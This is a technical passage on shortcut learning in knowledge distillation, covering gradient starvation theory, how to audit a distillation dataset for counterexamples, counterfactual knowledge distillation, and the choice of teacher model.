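The formula $1-\rho^2$ describes one moment in training, just after the student has learned the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar follow training from start to finish in their model, where the hard task is to tell whether two bits differ. At first, the two features grow at similar proportional rates and the shortcut does not hold the hard feature back. But the shortcut gets a much larger initial push, by a factor of about the square root of the number of input bits. Once the network relies on the shortcut, the hard feature's growth shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident in its answers.

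Their main theorem covers conflicting examples that become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut is right and zero where it is wrong. If the conflicting share stays constant, they can prove less. The shortcut should stop growing once it reaches a logit of $\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$, which is the best shortcut-only answer. In an idealised model of a single hidden unit, the hard feature then grows exponentially at the rate

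$$R=\frac{1-\rho^2}{2}\,\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The next table applies their formula to a hard feature that starts at a size of 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.05. The step counts are calculated for this one-unit model and are not suitable for planning a real training run.

| Shortcut rate ρ | Growth rate R | Steps until the hard feature overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.412 | about 340 |
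| 0.9 | 0.280 | about 530 |
| 0.99 | 0.053 | about 2,900 |
| 0.999 | 0.0076 | about 21,000 |

As the rate approaches 1, the number of steps grows without limit and eventually exceeds any fixed budget. At exactly 1, there is also no loss that only learning the hard task could remove. Both explanations of the failure therefore hold in these models, which answers part of the question that the parity experiment left open.

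LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations of full networks agree with the general pattern. In one run with ten hidden units and 10 per cent conflicting examples, the hard feature stayed suppressed throughout. When the share of conflicting examples was larger, several units started to learn the hard feature at around step 500. The network then split into units that followed the hard feature and units that followed the shortcut, which it never completely forgot.

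The training procedure may change these times. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* proves that training on the full dataset at each step favours shortcuts in the long run, while the noise of small batches favours the correct feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar also used batches, yet the shortcut dominated in their theorem. The two results need not conflict, because LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers a training run of limited length, while the other result describes where training eventually settles.

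### Gradient starvation

Researchers call this loss of signal gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a more general definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of one feature in the data and $z_2^*$ the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

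$$\frac{\partial z_2^*}{\partial (s_1^2)}<0,$$

that is, if making the first feature stronger leaves the network responding less to the second. They proved that this happens when the two features overlap in the training examples and the first is stronger. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly during training.

In one of their demonstrations, a small change in the data changed what a network learned. They trained it on two crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. The crescents interlocked slightly, so no straight line could separate them, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them. The network now used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different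 architecture and several standard forms of regularisation all failed to bring the curved boundary back. In the original data, the few points that crossed the line had worked like counterexamples to a rule based on the horizontal coordinate alone.

Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss an earlier thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can reach zero training loss either by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Once it has learned to follow the arrows, it gains nothing more from the book, even though the book contains plenty of information about chess.

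In an experiment with coloured digits, even common counterexamples did not help, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict the label at most 75 per cent of the time. Colour predicted it in 80 per cent of examples in one training set and 90 per cent in the other. On a test set where the colours were usually misleading, an ordinary network scored 23.7 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for one trained on grey digits.

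Under the formula from Ye and colleagues, a hard feature with a noise variance of 0.04 gets only a fifth of the weight when the shortcut's noise variance is 0.01. In distillation, the teacher's answers replace the labels, so an erratic teacher adds noise of this kind. A few counterexamples are enough to favour the hard task only if the hard feature predicts the teacher's answers better than the shortcut does.

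Pezeshki and colleagues then tested the explanation by adding a penalty on large logits to the training loss, which keeps the network from becoming extremely confident based on colour alone. Accuracy on the misleading test set rose to 68.4 per cent. The network had still learned the colour rule, since it scored 9.4 per cent when only the colour was left in the picture, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less confident in that rule, so the shape of the digit could override it. They tuned all the methods with access to the test conditions, so the score shows what is possible rather than what a developer should expect. The penalty would probably not help with a simple cue that is always right, since a student could reach the preferred logit on every example from the cue alone.

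### Why soft targets can make the failure permanent

The theory of gradient starvation mostly concerns training on one-hot labels, which give a probability of 1 to the right answer and 0 to the rest. A network with finite logits can never match such a label exactly. If the shortcut is always right and produces a logit gap of 10, the network's predicted probability is still off by about 0.000045, roughly one eleven-thousandth of its initial error.

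Unlike a hard label, a soft target of 0.99 can be matched exactly, with a logit gap of 4.6. If the teacher gives 0.99 to the right answer on every example, a student that uses a fully reliable cue reaches zero loss and zero gradient. Wu and colleagues note that using output matching instead would make no difference, because it has the same minimum as cross-entropy on soft targets.

Suppose training continues for a very long time and only the strength of the shortcut is still changing. As the student approaches a soft target, its error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, so the total signal the hard feature receives is finite. With one-hot labels, the error after $t$ steps is roughly proportional to $1/t$, so the sum of the errors grows without limit, though extremely slowly. A network trained on labels might therefore eventually learn the hard task, while one trained on identical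 soft targets might never do so. This difference may matter little in practice, since Pezeshki and colleagues trained on labels and longer training did not help with the separated crescents.

Once there are counterexamples, soft targets have an advantage over labels. With them, the only perfect solution has $S=0$, so a student whose teacher ignores the cue should end up ignoring it completely too. With labels and a shortcut rate of 0.9, the best $S$ falls from 2.94 when the student knows nothing of the hard task to 1.47 when the student has mastered it, but no further. (These values minimise the loss that Qiu and colleagues use for a network with separate shortcut and hard parts.) In their experiments, networks kept a reliable shortcut long after learning the hard task, but gradually lost one that was right only about 60 per cent of the time.

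### When the teacher's confidence varies

A real teacher's confidence varies between inputs, so a fully reliable shortcut may still leave some loss. Suppose the teacher assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99 on half of the examples with the same cue and 0.90 on the other half. The best shortcut-only student outputs the average, 0.945, and its loss is about 0.022 nats. With a perfectly certain teacher, the loss would be the same if the cue were random in about one example in 150.

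The two losses differ in how useful they are to the student. When the shortcut is always right, all examples with the same cue have the same correct answer to the hard task, so that answer cannot explain why the teacher is more confident on some of them than on others. The student can reduce the loss only by learning something that predicts the teacher's confidence.

In the parity data, a teacher might learn one of the hard tasks less well and so be less confident when the control bits select it. A student could then match the teacher perfectly by taking the answer from the simple bits and the confidence from the control bits, without using the hard bits. With birds, the teacher might be less confident when the bird is far away, and the student could learn to judge distance. Soft outputs help more when the teacher's uncertainty depends on details that also separate the species. If the teacher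 gives a flamingo some probability of being a spoonbill because of the shape of its bill, the student has to look at bills to predict that probability.

Some evidence suggests that students do learn which features go with confidence. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compares the features that a student, its teacher and a baseline network use at different levels of confidence. The student's pattern is close to the teacher's, but the student learns fewer features overall and reaches high confidence by combining them more effectively. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the remaining features are useful for classification in its experiments. On a dataset with a fully reliable cue, however, a student that learns fewer features could just as well keep the cue and drop the features of the bird itself.

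Soft outputs can nevertheless carry a lot of information. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a teacher on points in a plane with random labels from three classes, which the teacher could only memorise. They then trained students on 60 per cent of those points and tested them on the rest. Students trained on the labels scored about 30 per cent, no better than guessing, while those trained on the teacher's soft outputs scored about 50 per cent. The soft outputs therefore contained some information about the shape of the teacher's function between the points.

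Behrens and Zdeborová also taught small transformers to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. At a temperature of 10, some students recovered all the held-out sums that their teacher had memorised. At 0.1, where the targets are nearly one-hot, the students' performance no longer depended on the teacher. However, when teachers had memorised their sums without learning to add, their students failed on new sums at the high temperature, even after training five times as long as the teachers. At low temperatures, students of the same teachers could learn to add.

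In principle, a student could learn the hard task even at a shortcut rate of 1 by reconstructing a good teacher's function in enough detail. These experiments suggest that this is possible, but not that it is likely, because the students had the same capacity as their teachers and Behrens and Zdeborová had not planted an easy cue that could remove most of the loss first. The bird students did have such a cue, and they did poorly despite their teachers' soft outputs.

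### When the hard task is only slightly harder

So far we have assumed that the student learns the shortcut completely before it makes any progress on the hard task. If the two are close in difficulty, the student may learn part of the hard task while there is still enough error to learn from.

In the simplest model, each feature grows at a constant rate multiplied by the remaining error. Both stop growing when $H+S=4.6$, and each one's share of that total is proportional to its rate. If the student learns the shortcut ten times as fast, the shortcut makes up ten elevenths of the total, which leaves $H$ at about 0.42. If the cue then disappeared, the student would still choose the right answer, but with a probability of only 60 per cent. If the cue pointed to a wrong answer, the student would follow it, because it has learned the hard feature too weakly to override the shortcut.

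Parity should do much worse than this because its features start with almost no signal and grow in proportion to their current size. By the time the hard feature is large enough to matter, the shortcut has already removed the error. Many natural tasks offer easier first steps. Qiu and colleagues model such tasks with staircase functions, which add together $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on, so that a network can learn one bit and use it to learn the next. When the shortcut and the hard task were both staircases, the network learned them at the same time.

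A shortcut can hurt learning even when it is about as hard as the intended task. In one test, the hard task was to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, and the shortcut was a second photograph of either a car or a truck, which matched the answer 95 per cent of the time. Cars and trucks are much harder to tell apart than a handwritten 0 and 1. The network was scored on a scale where 0 meant guessing and 1 meant always being right about the animal, and adding the shortcut still lowered its score from 0.70 to 0.375.

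A student is less likely to depend on the shortcut if it has already partly learned the hard feature when distillation begins. Qiu and colleagues compared networks with random starting weights to networks already trained on ImageNet. On images that combined a vehicle with an easier picture, the pretrained networks made little use of the shortcut throughout training, even when it was very reliable. Their internal features were good enough to recognise the vehicles almost from the start, so they did not have to learn to recognise them from the small error that remained after using the shortcut.

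## Checking and changing the distillation data

Counterexamples, where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, determine whether training pushes the student to learn the hard task, so a developer should count them before training. Counting them requires a list of candidate shortcuts, a way to detect each one, and the right answer for every example. In distillation the teacher provides the answers, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

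### Counting counterexamples

Candidate shortcuts usually come from how people collected the data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists several known cases. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the image, and another recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals. To list candidates, a developer can start with everything known about an example's origin, such as its source, date, device and file format, and then add simple properties of the input, such as its size, brightness, length and background.

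For each candidate cue, the developer counts how often it occurs with each of the teacher's answers. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives counts of this kind for 1,507 microscope images of rat ovarian follicles, the structures that contain the egg cells. Biologists distinguish primordial follicles from growing ones by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger.

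| Class | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

Size predicts the right class in 1,235 images (82 per cent) and the wrong one in 272 (18 per cent). All the counterexamples are conflicting, because every follicle has a size. Counting them separately for each class is important, because if all 272 were large primordial follicles, every small follicle would still be primordial, and a student could rely on that half of the shortcut without making an error.

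### Training a model on the shortcut alone

The developer can train a small network on the cue alone to measure how well the cue reproduces the teacher's soft targets, which a table of counts doesn't show. In the bird example, this network would receive only the corner with the digit and learn to match the teacher's outputs. Its remaining loss estimates the shortcut-only loss calculated earlier. If this is close to zero, learning about birds will barely reduce the real student's loss.

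The individual losses are even more useful than the average. Suppose that a teacher is always certain of one of two answers, and that the cue is wrong in 10 of 10,000 examples. The best cue-only model gives a probability of 0.999 to the answer that the cue indicates. Its loss is about 0.001 nats on an ordinary example and 6.9 nats on a counterexample. The average is only 0.008 nats, which is easy to overlook, but sorting the examples by loss puts all ten counterexamples at the top of the list. The model cannot lower their loss by memorising them, because their corners look just like those of the other examples.

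A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't build a cue-only model, but can use a deliberately weak student instead. This is a network with few layers, trained for a short time or on blurred images. Just Train Twice, a method for ordinary training on labels, similarly trains a weak model first, then trains the final model with more weight on the examples the weak one got wrong. In distillation, the developer would look for examples where the weak student's outputs are far from the teacher's.

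If a weak student matches the teacher on almost every input, it has found either a shortcut or an easy task, and the developer has to check what it responds to to tell which. The data may still contain a shortcut if the student fails to match the teacher, because a very weak network might not be able to use a difficult cue. Qiu and colleagues found that one such cue, a photograph of a car or truck, hindered learning about cats and dogs.

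Heatmaps highlight the pixels that contributed most to a network's answer, but they may miss a shortcut. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, first examined a follicle detector with heatmaps. The maps suggested that the detector did not rely on layers of cells, but did not show what it used instead. They then trained a classifier on the follicles and used a generative model to change each image until the classifier's answer changed. The follicles grew or shrank, which revealed that the shortcut was size, a cue that heatmaps can't highlight because it has no location in an image.

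Inspecting such explanations one by one takes time, so Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heatmaps to let a person inspect a whole cluster at once. Delzer and Bender tested whether these clusters could replace hand-made labels of which images contained the cue. SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and with very rare counterexamples, which an audit most needs to find.

### Predicting which feature will win

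The audit may produce many candidates, some more dangerous than others. In 2026, researchers tested whether a single number per feature, its feature strength, could predict which of two features a language model would learn. They used 37 properties of a text, such as its language, its tone, and whether it contained code or a false claim. In one case, a model learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When the researchers then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, they found that it had learned to recognise the language rather than the code.

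They repeated this for 663 pairs of features, with two training sets for each pair. For features A and B, let $d_{AB}$ be the average log-odds with which the trained classifier follows A instead of B on the unseen combinations. They found that

$$d_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B,$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two feature strengths. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two ratings predicting the result of a game. If A had a strength of 9 and B a strength of 3, the classifier would follow A with odds of about 400 to 1.

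To test the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the rest, and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4 per cent of pairs when they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and for 96.5 per cent when they trained only a linear classifier on its activations. The strongest features included the language of a passage and spelling with digits in place of letters, both of which affect the whole text. Lying, harmful advice and flattering agreement were among the weakest. A student meant to learn lie detection from its teacher may therefore learn almost any consistent difference in style between the true and false passages instead.

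A developer could partly estimate a feature's strength before training the student. For the linear classifiers, strength was close to a simple measure of how far the feature moved the model's average activations. For fine-tuning, the change in activation at the position just before the answer ranked the features almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The fine-tuning ranking was also similar in four other models, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92.

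The method has not been tested in distillation. These classifiers learned from labels and started from a pretrained language model, so their rankings may not apply to a student that starts from random weights. The formula also worked less well with more than two classes. The researchers gave their overall account about an 80 per cent chance of being correct, but thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong. For now, feature strength is better for deciding which candidates to check first than for concluding that one is harmless.

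### A worked audit

If a developer checks 1,000 randomly drawn examples for a given shortcut and finds no counterexamples, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true share of counterexamples is about 0.3 per cent. If the true share is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.003.

If a random sample of 1,000 examples contains no counterexamples, a dataset of 10,000 could still contain about 30, and a dataset of a million about 3,000. The developer therefore cannot tell from the sample whether to expect total failure or delayed learning. In Wu and colleagues' parity experiments, the students failed when the shortcut accompanied every example, but a clean sample of 1,000 could also come from a dataset where the shortcut accompanies slightly fewer than all examples. If 10 of 10,000 examples are counterexamples, a random 1,000 will miss all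 of them about 35 per cent of the time.

Lowering the upper bound to one in 10,000 requires checking about 30,000 examples and finding no counterexamples. When software can detect the cue, scanning the entire dataset is easier, but the developer still has to check the results by hand. A detector that is wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases would report about 50 false counterexamples in 10,000 examples, more than the number of real ones that the sample could not rule out.

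The next table shows how different counts affect a student trained on 10,000 examples. The values are calculated rather than measured, and they assume two equally common answers and a teacher that is always certain, so a student that only guesses has a loss of 0.693 nats. The last two columns give the gradient for the hard task just after the student has learned the shortcut, as a share of its value without the shortcut.

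| Counterexamples | Loss left, cue missing | Loss left, cue wrong | Gradient left, cue missing | Gradient left, cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.056 | 1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.325 | 10% | 36% |

With no counterexamples, the hard task has no gradient left. With 10, the gradient is so weak that a real training run may end before it has an effect. If the student trains on batches of 128 examples, only about one batch in eight contains a counterexample, and the student can easily memorise ten examples. With 100, a long delay is more likely. With 1,000 conflicting counterexamples, more than a third of the gradient remains.

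Conflicting counterexamples are worth more than the same number of neutral ones, because they leave some error on the agreeing examples as well.

To check whether the dataset contains counterexamples, the developer has to look at the examples with the highest loss instead of relying on the average. A small remaining loss doesn't prove that there are any, because a teacher whose confidence varies can leave more loss than ten counterexamples do, even when the cue is perfectly reliable.

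### Letting the teacher label new inputs

In distillation, the developer can label new inputs by running the teacher on them, instead of having someone label each one by hand as in ordinary training. If the teacher doesn't use the shortcut, the developer can create as many counterexamples as there is time to run the teacher on.

When the cue is known and easy to find, the simplest repair is to edit it. The developer can paste a random digit over the original one or cover the corner to hide it. In Chormai and colleagues' experiments with bird photographs, student models did better when none of their training photographs had a digit than when half had a matching one. For this kind of cue, removing the shortcut from every example is therefore better than adding some clean examples to the old ones.

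Editing is harder when the cue is spread over the input. The developer may then be able to recombine inputs, for instance by pasting a flamingo onto a background that usually appears with cranes. The developer may also be able to collect new inputs from a source where the cue isn't linked to the answer. These inputs don't need labels either.

After editing an image, the developer should run the teacher on it and compare the output with the output for the original. If the teacher recognises birds, a new digit in the corner should hardly change its answer. If the answer does change, either the teacher uses the digit, and the developer needs a different teacher or a different way of using this one, or the edit has damaged the bird, and the developer needs to edit the image better.

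Sometimes the only practical choice is to throw away most of the examples that contain the cue. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that students can do surprisingly well with little data. They trained pairs of identical students, one on labels and one on the outputs of a teacher that had seen the full dataset. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, cutting the students' data to a fifth lowered accuracy by about 21 points with labels (from 74.4 to 53.2 per cent) but only about 7 with distillation (from 76.5 to 69.9). However, they chose the fifth at random. Examples that lack a cue may be unusual in other ways, so a developer who keeps only those may lose more accuracy.

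The developer can also select new inputs by running the teacher and a partly trained student on unlabelled data and keeping the inputs on which they disagree most. For example, a student that identifies birds by the digit in the corner of the image will disagree with its teacher about a flamingo with a mismatched 0. But if the digits match the birds in the new data too, the two models will rarely disagree, and the developer will have to create images with mismatched digits.

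### More data is not enough

Enlarging the distillation dataset doesn't by itself make a student much more like its teacher, although it did in one easy case. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) first trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, then distilled it into a network of the same design using 60,000 digits and up to 697,932 other images of handwriting. With enough examples, student and teacher gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of test images.

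The same approach was much less successful with CIFAR-100 and larger networks. Adding artificial images from a generative network to the distillation dataset, with the teacher providing the targets, raised the student's agreement with the teacher on the test set. But agreement stayed below 80 per cent, even though both networks had the same design. On the distillation dataset, agreement fell as the dataset grew, to 95 per cent with 50,000 artificial images. More data identified the teacher's solution more precisely but also made it harder for the student to reach.

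*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* then compared several ways of creating additional inputs, using a group of five networks as the teacher. Mixup, which blends two images into one, produced the highest agreement between student and teacher. According to the supplement, the teacher labelled the blended image directly, whereas ordinary mixup would also blend the labels. At a temperature of 4, agreement was 86 per cent with mixup, compared with 84.5 per cent with ordinary crops and flips. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers made the student worse on every measure.

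In another test, the teacher learned from half of the CIFAR-100 training images, and students were distilled on the same half, the other half or both. Students trained on the other half agreed with the teacher more often than those trained on the teacher's half, but were less accurate. Students trained on both halves did best.

Stanton and colleagues concluded that the wrong choice of data was not the main reason students agreed poorly with their teachers. In a simplified experiment, the student failed to match the teacher even on its own distillation data unless its starting weights were already close to the teacher's. They did not plant a shortcut, so this conclusion doesn't carry over to a dataset with a fully reliable one. Their students had data that required the hard task and could not fully match the teacher on it, whereas a digit-reading student can match its teacher's answers on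 the whole dataset without having learned anything about birds. A developer should therefore choose new inputs that break a particular shortcut but are still similar to those the teacher can handle.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation creates such inputs without requiring anyone to name the shortcut in advance. A counterfactual in this sense is an input changed just enough for a model to give a different answer. The method starts with a student that has already been trained and repeats the following steps:

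1. A generative model edits an image until the student changes its answer, say from "not blond" to "blond".
2. The teacher compares the original with the edited image and judges whether the person's hair really has changed colour.
3. If the hair has changed, the edited image gets the new label. If only something else has changed, such as a copyright tag, it keeps the old one.
4. The student trains again with the edited images included.

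An edited image that keeps its old label is a conflicting counterexample, because the cue now points to the wrong answer. The student's mistake determines what the edit changes, so the method targets whichever shortcut the student currently uses. In their 2023 experiments, Bender and colleagues continued each edit until the student was 80 per cent confident in the new answer, because an image exactly on the student's boundary between two answers would have taught it little.

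The teacher can be a person, since it only has to judge pairs of images. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut. Bender and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, because anyone with such data should train on it directly. In distillation, however, developers often have a good teacher but not its training data, so this setup is close to the normal case.

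One test of the method used photographs of celebrities from the CelebA dataset. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was a copyright tag or a change in brightness or colour. When the shortcut matched the hair in every training image, the student's accuracy fell to as low as 50 per cent on a test set without that link, which is no better than guessing. The teacher network scored 91 per cent on the same set. Each round of editing changed 500 images, and there were up to 5 rounds, or up to 12 when the shortcut was fully reliable. After the edits, the student's accuracy was closer to the teacher's for all three shortcuts.

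The 2025 version used a better image editor and compared the method with others on five tasks. In the first four, the experimenters used 1,000 images and fixed the correlation between shortcut and class at 0.96. If this is an ordinary correlation between two balanced features, about 20 of the images were counterexamples. The scores are averages over four equally weighted groups (each of the two classes with and without the shortcut), so a model that follows only the shortcut scores 50 per cent.

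| Method | Bright square | Smile | Blond hair | Tumour | Follicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on a balanced selection of the existing examples. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to the shortcut. Both methods used information about which images contained the cue. Counterfactual distillation did not, but it still came first on four of the five tasks. On the squares, reweighting a handful of counterexamples barely helped, but creating new ones raised the score from 51.1 to 94.5 per cent. Creating counterexamples also worked when the shortcut was fully reliable, where reweighting is impossible because the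 data contain no counterexamples.

The benefit came from the teacher's judgement, not just from the additional images. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that accepted and rejected images at random, the student's performance fell to chance level. Delzer and Bender later compared five correction methods under scarce data and strong shortcuts, and found that counterfactual distillation was the most consistently effective. Sidney Bender is an author of both the method and the comparison, so the comparison is not fully independent evidence.

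Two related methods edit inputs until the teacher, not the student, changes its answer. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) replaces half of a small set of training examples with edited versions of the other half. In a demonstration with points in a plane, this brought the student's decision boundary closer to the teacher's than the same number of ordinary examples did. *COFFEQA* (2026) extends the approach to answering questions about a given text and finds that distillation from few examples is especially hard when those examples lie close to the teacher's decision boundary.

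Both methods are meant to reduce the amount of data needed, but they could also break shortcuts. If the teacher ignores the digit, the smallest edit that changes its answer should change the bird and leave the digit alone. A flamingo with a 1 becomes a spoonbill with a 1, which is another counterexample to the shortcut.

### When the repair fails

A teacher that uses the shortcut reproduces it in its labels. If the teacher also relies on the digits, it will label a flamingo with a 0 as a spoonbill, and the edited photograph will make the shortcut look even more reliable. Pasting in random digits would then produce a dataset in which the digit always predicts the target but the bird does not.

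A developer who has to use such a teacher can show it the original photograph and give the student a version without the digit. Abbasi tested a similar arrangement with internet traffic, using a teacher that had learned to rely on a planted feature and a student that never received that feature. The student did not learn the shortcut, and it classified known types of traffic just as well as a student with an unbiased teacher. But it was slightly overconfident, with a calibration error 0.0086 higher, because the shortcut had made its teacher overconfident.

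The teacher may also handle some edited inputs poorly, but it still answers them, and the student learns to imitate those answers. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* reports that students can inherit properties of their teachers other than skill at the task, and vulnerability to misleading inputs is among those it examines. Results also depend on the quality of the editor. On the tumour images, counterfactual distillation scored 48.4 to 55.3 per cent with three older editors, no better than with no correction, and 78.7 per cent with the newest one.

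An edit may itself become a shortcut. If a developer covers the digit only in the flamingo photographs, a model can use the patch to identify flamingos. Developers should edit every class in the same way, including examples that don't need it.

Removing one cue may also lead the student to rely on another. In the collages by Wu and colleagues, students that followed the box ignored both the photograph and the clothing. A developer who removed only the box would probably get a student that relies on the clothing. In the 2025 experiments on blond hair, the edits first added or removed make-up and changed the hair only after the correction.

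A student can also reach a lower loss by combining several cues than by using any one of them. Suppose that two cues are each wrong in 100 of 10,000 examples, independently of each other, so that only about one example contradicts both. A student that uses one cue has a loss of 0.056 nats, but a student that combines the two can reduce it to about 0.015. An audit that checks each cue separately would find 100 counterexamples for each and overestimate how much the student still has to learn from them. The developer can avoid this by training the cue-only model on all the candidate cues together, and should repeat the audit after each repair.

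### How many counterexamples are enough

Nobody has found a number of counterexamples that works in general. In theory, a single counterexample stops the shortcut from fitting the data perfectly, but experiments show that far more may be needed. Qiu and colleagues' parity networks succeeded with 1 per cent counterexamples when the supply of new examples was unlimited, but did much less well on a small fixed dataset. The follicle images contained 272 counterexamples, 18 per cent of the total, and the uncorrected model still scored only 65.9 per cent.

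The 2026 experiments on feature strength also tested counterexamples, whose labels followed the weaker feature. Their effect depended on their number, not their share of the dataset. This is consistent with the gradient calculation, in which the share determines how fast the hard feature grows at each step. A larger dataset takes more steps per epoch, so the student still trains on a given set of counterexamples just as often in each epoch. A developer who doubles the dataset with ordinary examples may therefore not need to double the counterexamples.

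The variety of the added examples matters too. In the same experiments, the researchers added one of the two missing combinations, such as Spanish prose, and tested the classifier on the other, English code. The classifier was correct on the other combination for 69 per cent of feature pairs, but consistently failed when the unwanted feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats. The equivalent test with birds would show the student flamingos with the wrong digit but no spoonbills with the wrong digit.

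The number of counterexamples also matters for choosing between students. Developers use validation data to compare models and settings, and Delzer and Bender found that this choice became unreliable when the data contained very few counterexamples. If there are only ten, one more correct answer changes the measured accuracy on them by 10 percentage points. When the teacher can label new inputs, a developer should create enough counterexamples for validation as well as for training.

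## Choosing the teacher

Even with a well-chosen distillation dataset, a developer has to decide which teacher should label it, or whether to use a teacher at all. If a student trained on ordinary labels relied less on the shortcut than the distilled student, skipping distillation would be safer. To find out, the developer has to compare the distilled student with one that has the same design and is trained on the same inputs, but with ordinary labels.

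### Distilled students and their twins

Abbasi trained such twins in the study of encrypted internet traffic. Before computing the results, Abbasi fixed ten hypotheses, including that a distilled student would rely on a visible shortcut more than its twin did. The hard task was to recognise 102 web services, mainly from the size, direction and timing of their data packets. The planted shortcut had eight possible values. When it was set to match the service, it gave the remainder after dividing the service's number, from 0 to 101, by 8, so services 3, 11 and 19 all had the same value. Otherwise, its value was random.

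The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and each student about 101,000, and the cue was in the input to all of them. The next table shows how much macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each service equally, dropped in the flip test.

| Shortcut rate ρ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.103 | 0.800 |
| Student trained on labels | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.185 | 0.945 |
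| Distilled student | 0.000 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.870 |

At a rate of 0.9, the distilled student relied on the cue slightly more than its twin did, and at a rate of 1 it relied on the cue less. Averaged over both rates, the distilled student lost 0.032 less when the cue was switched, so the results did not support the hypothesis. The difference of 0.075 at a rate of 1 is hard to interpret because a student that does worse with the right cue also has less to lose when the cue is switched. In the main experiments, which had no planted cue, distillation with the same settings lowered macro-F1 by 0.016, and a similar drop here could account for part of the difference.

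The results at a rate of 0.9 are more informative about the choice of teacher. This teacher relied on the cue only about half as much as a student trained on labels did, but its student was no more robust than the twin.

This experiment could not have produced total failure, because a cue that is always right only narrows the 102 services down to 12 or 13, and the student still has to tell those apart. If all services were equally common, a student that only guessed would have a loss of 4.62 nats, and the cue alone would reduce this to about 2.55. In the parity experiment, the shortcut gave the complete answer. The traffic study therefore cannot show whether distillation makes total failure more or less likely than training on labels. It also used only one student size, three random seeds and one week of evaluation data for this test. Abbasi excluded natural candidates for shortcuts, such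 as server addresses, from the inputs.

As the previous section described, a student that never received the cue did not learn to use it but picked up some of its teacher's overconfidence. Abbasi had also predicted that such a teacher would make its student worse at detecting unfamiliar services, but the student's detection score rose by 0.020. A teacher that relies on a known shortcut may therefore be acceptable if the developer can withhold the cue from the student and correct the student's confidence afterwards.

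### Strong directions first

There is a theoretical reason to expect distillation to make matters worse. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, studied linear regression, where the training data vary more along some directions than others. Gradient descent learns the directions with the most variation first. If $\lambda$ measures the strength of a direction, a model trained on labels for time $t$ has learned a share

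$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

of the final weight along it. A student learns from a teacher that stopped at some time $T$, so it can learn only what the teacher had learned by then. Its share is the product

$$\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)\left(1-e^{-\lambda T}\right).$$

If a strong direction has $\lambda=1$ and a weak one has $\lambda=0.1$, a teacher that stops after learning 99 per cent of the strong direction has learned only 37 per cent of the weak one. A student trained for the same length of time learns 98 per cent of the strong direction but only 14 per cent of the weak one. A model trained on labels has learned 32 per cent of the weak direction when it reaches 98 per cent of the strong one. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that whenever the two models have learned a strong direction equally well, the student has learned less of any weaker one.

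They found the same tendency in a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and in a convolutional network trained on photographs. In most of their image experiments, students were also less confident than their teachers on examples that were hard for the teachers. This happened even when student and teacher had the same design, so the student's size cannot be the only reason.

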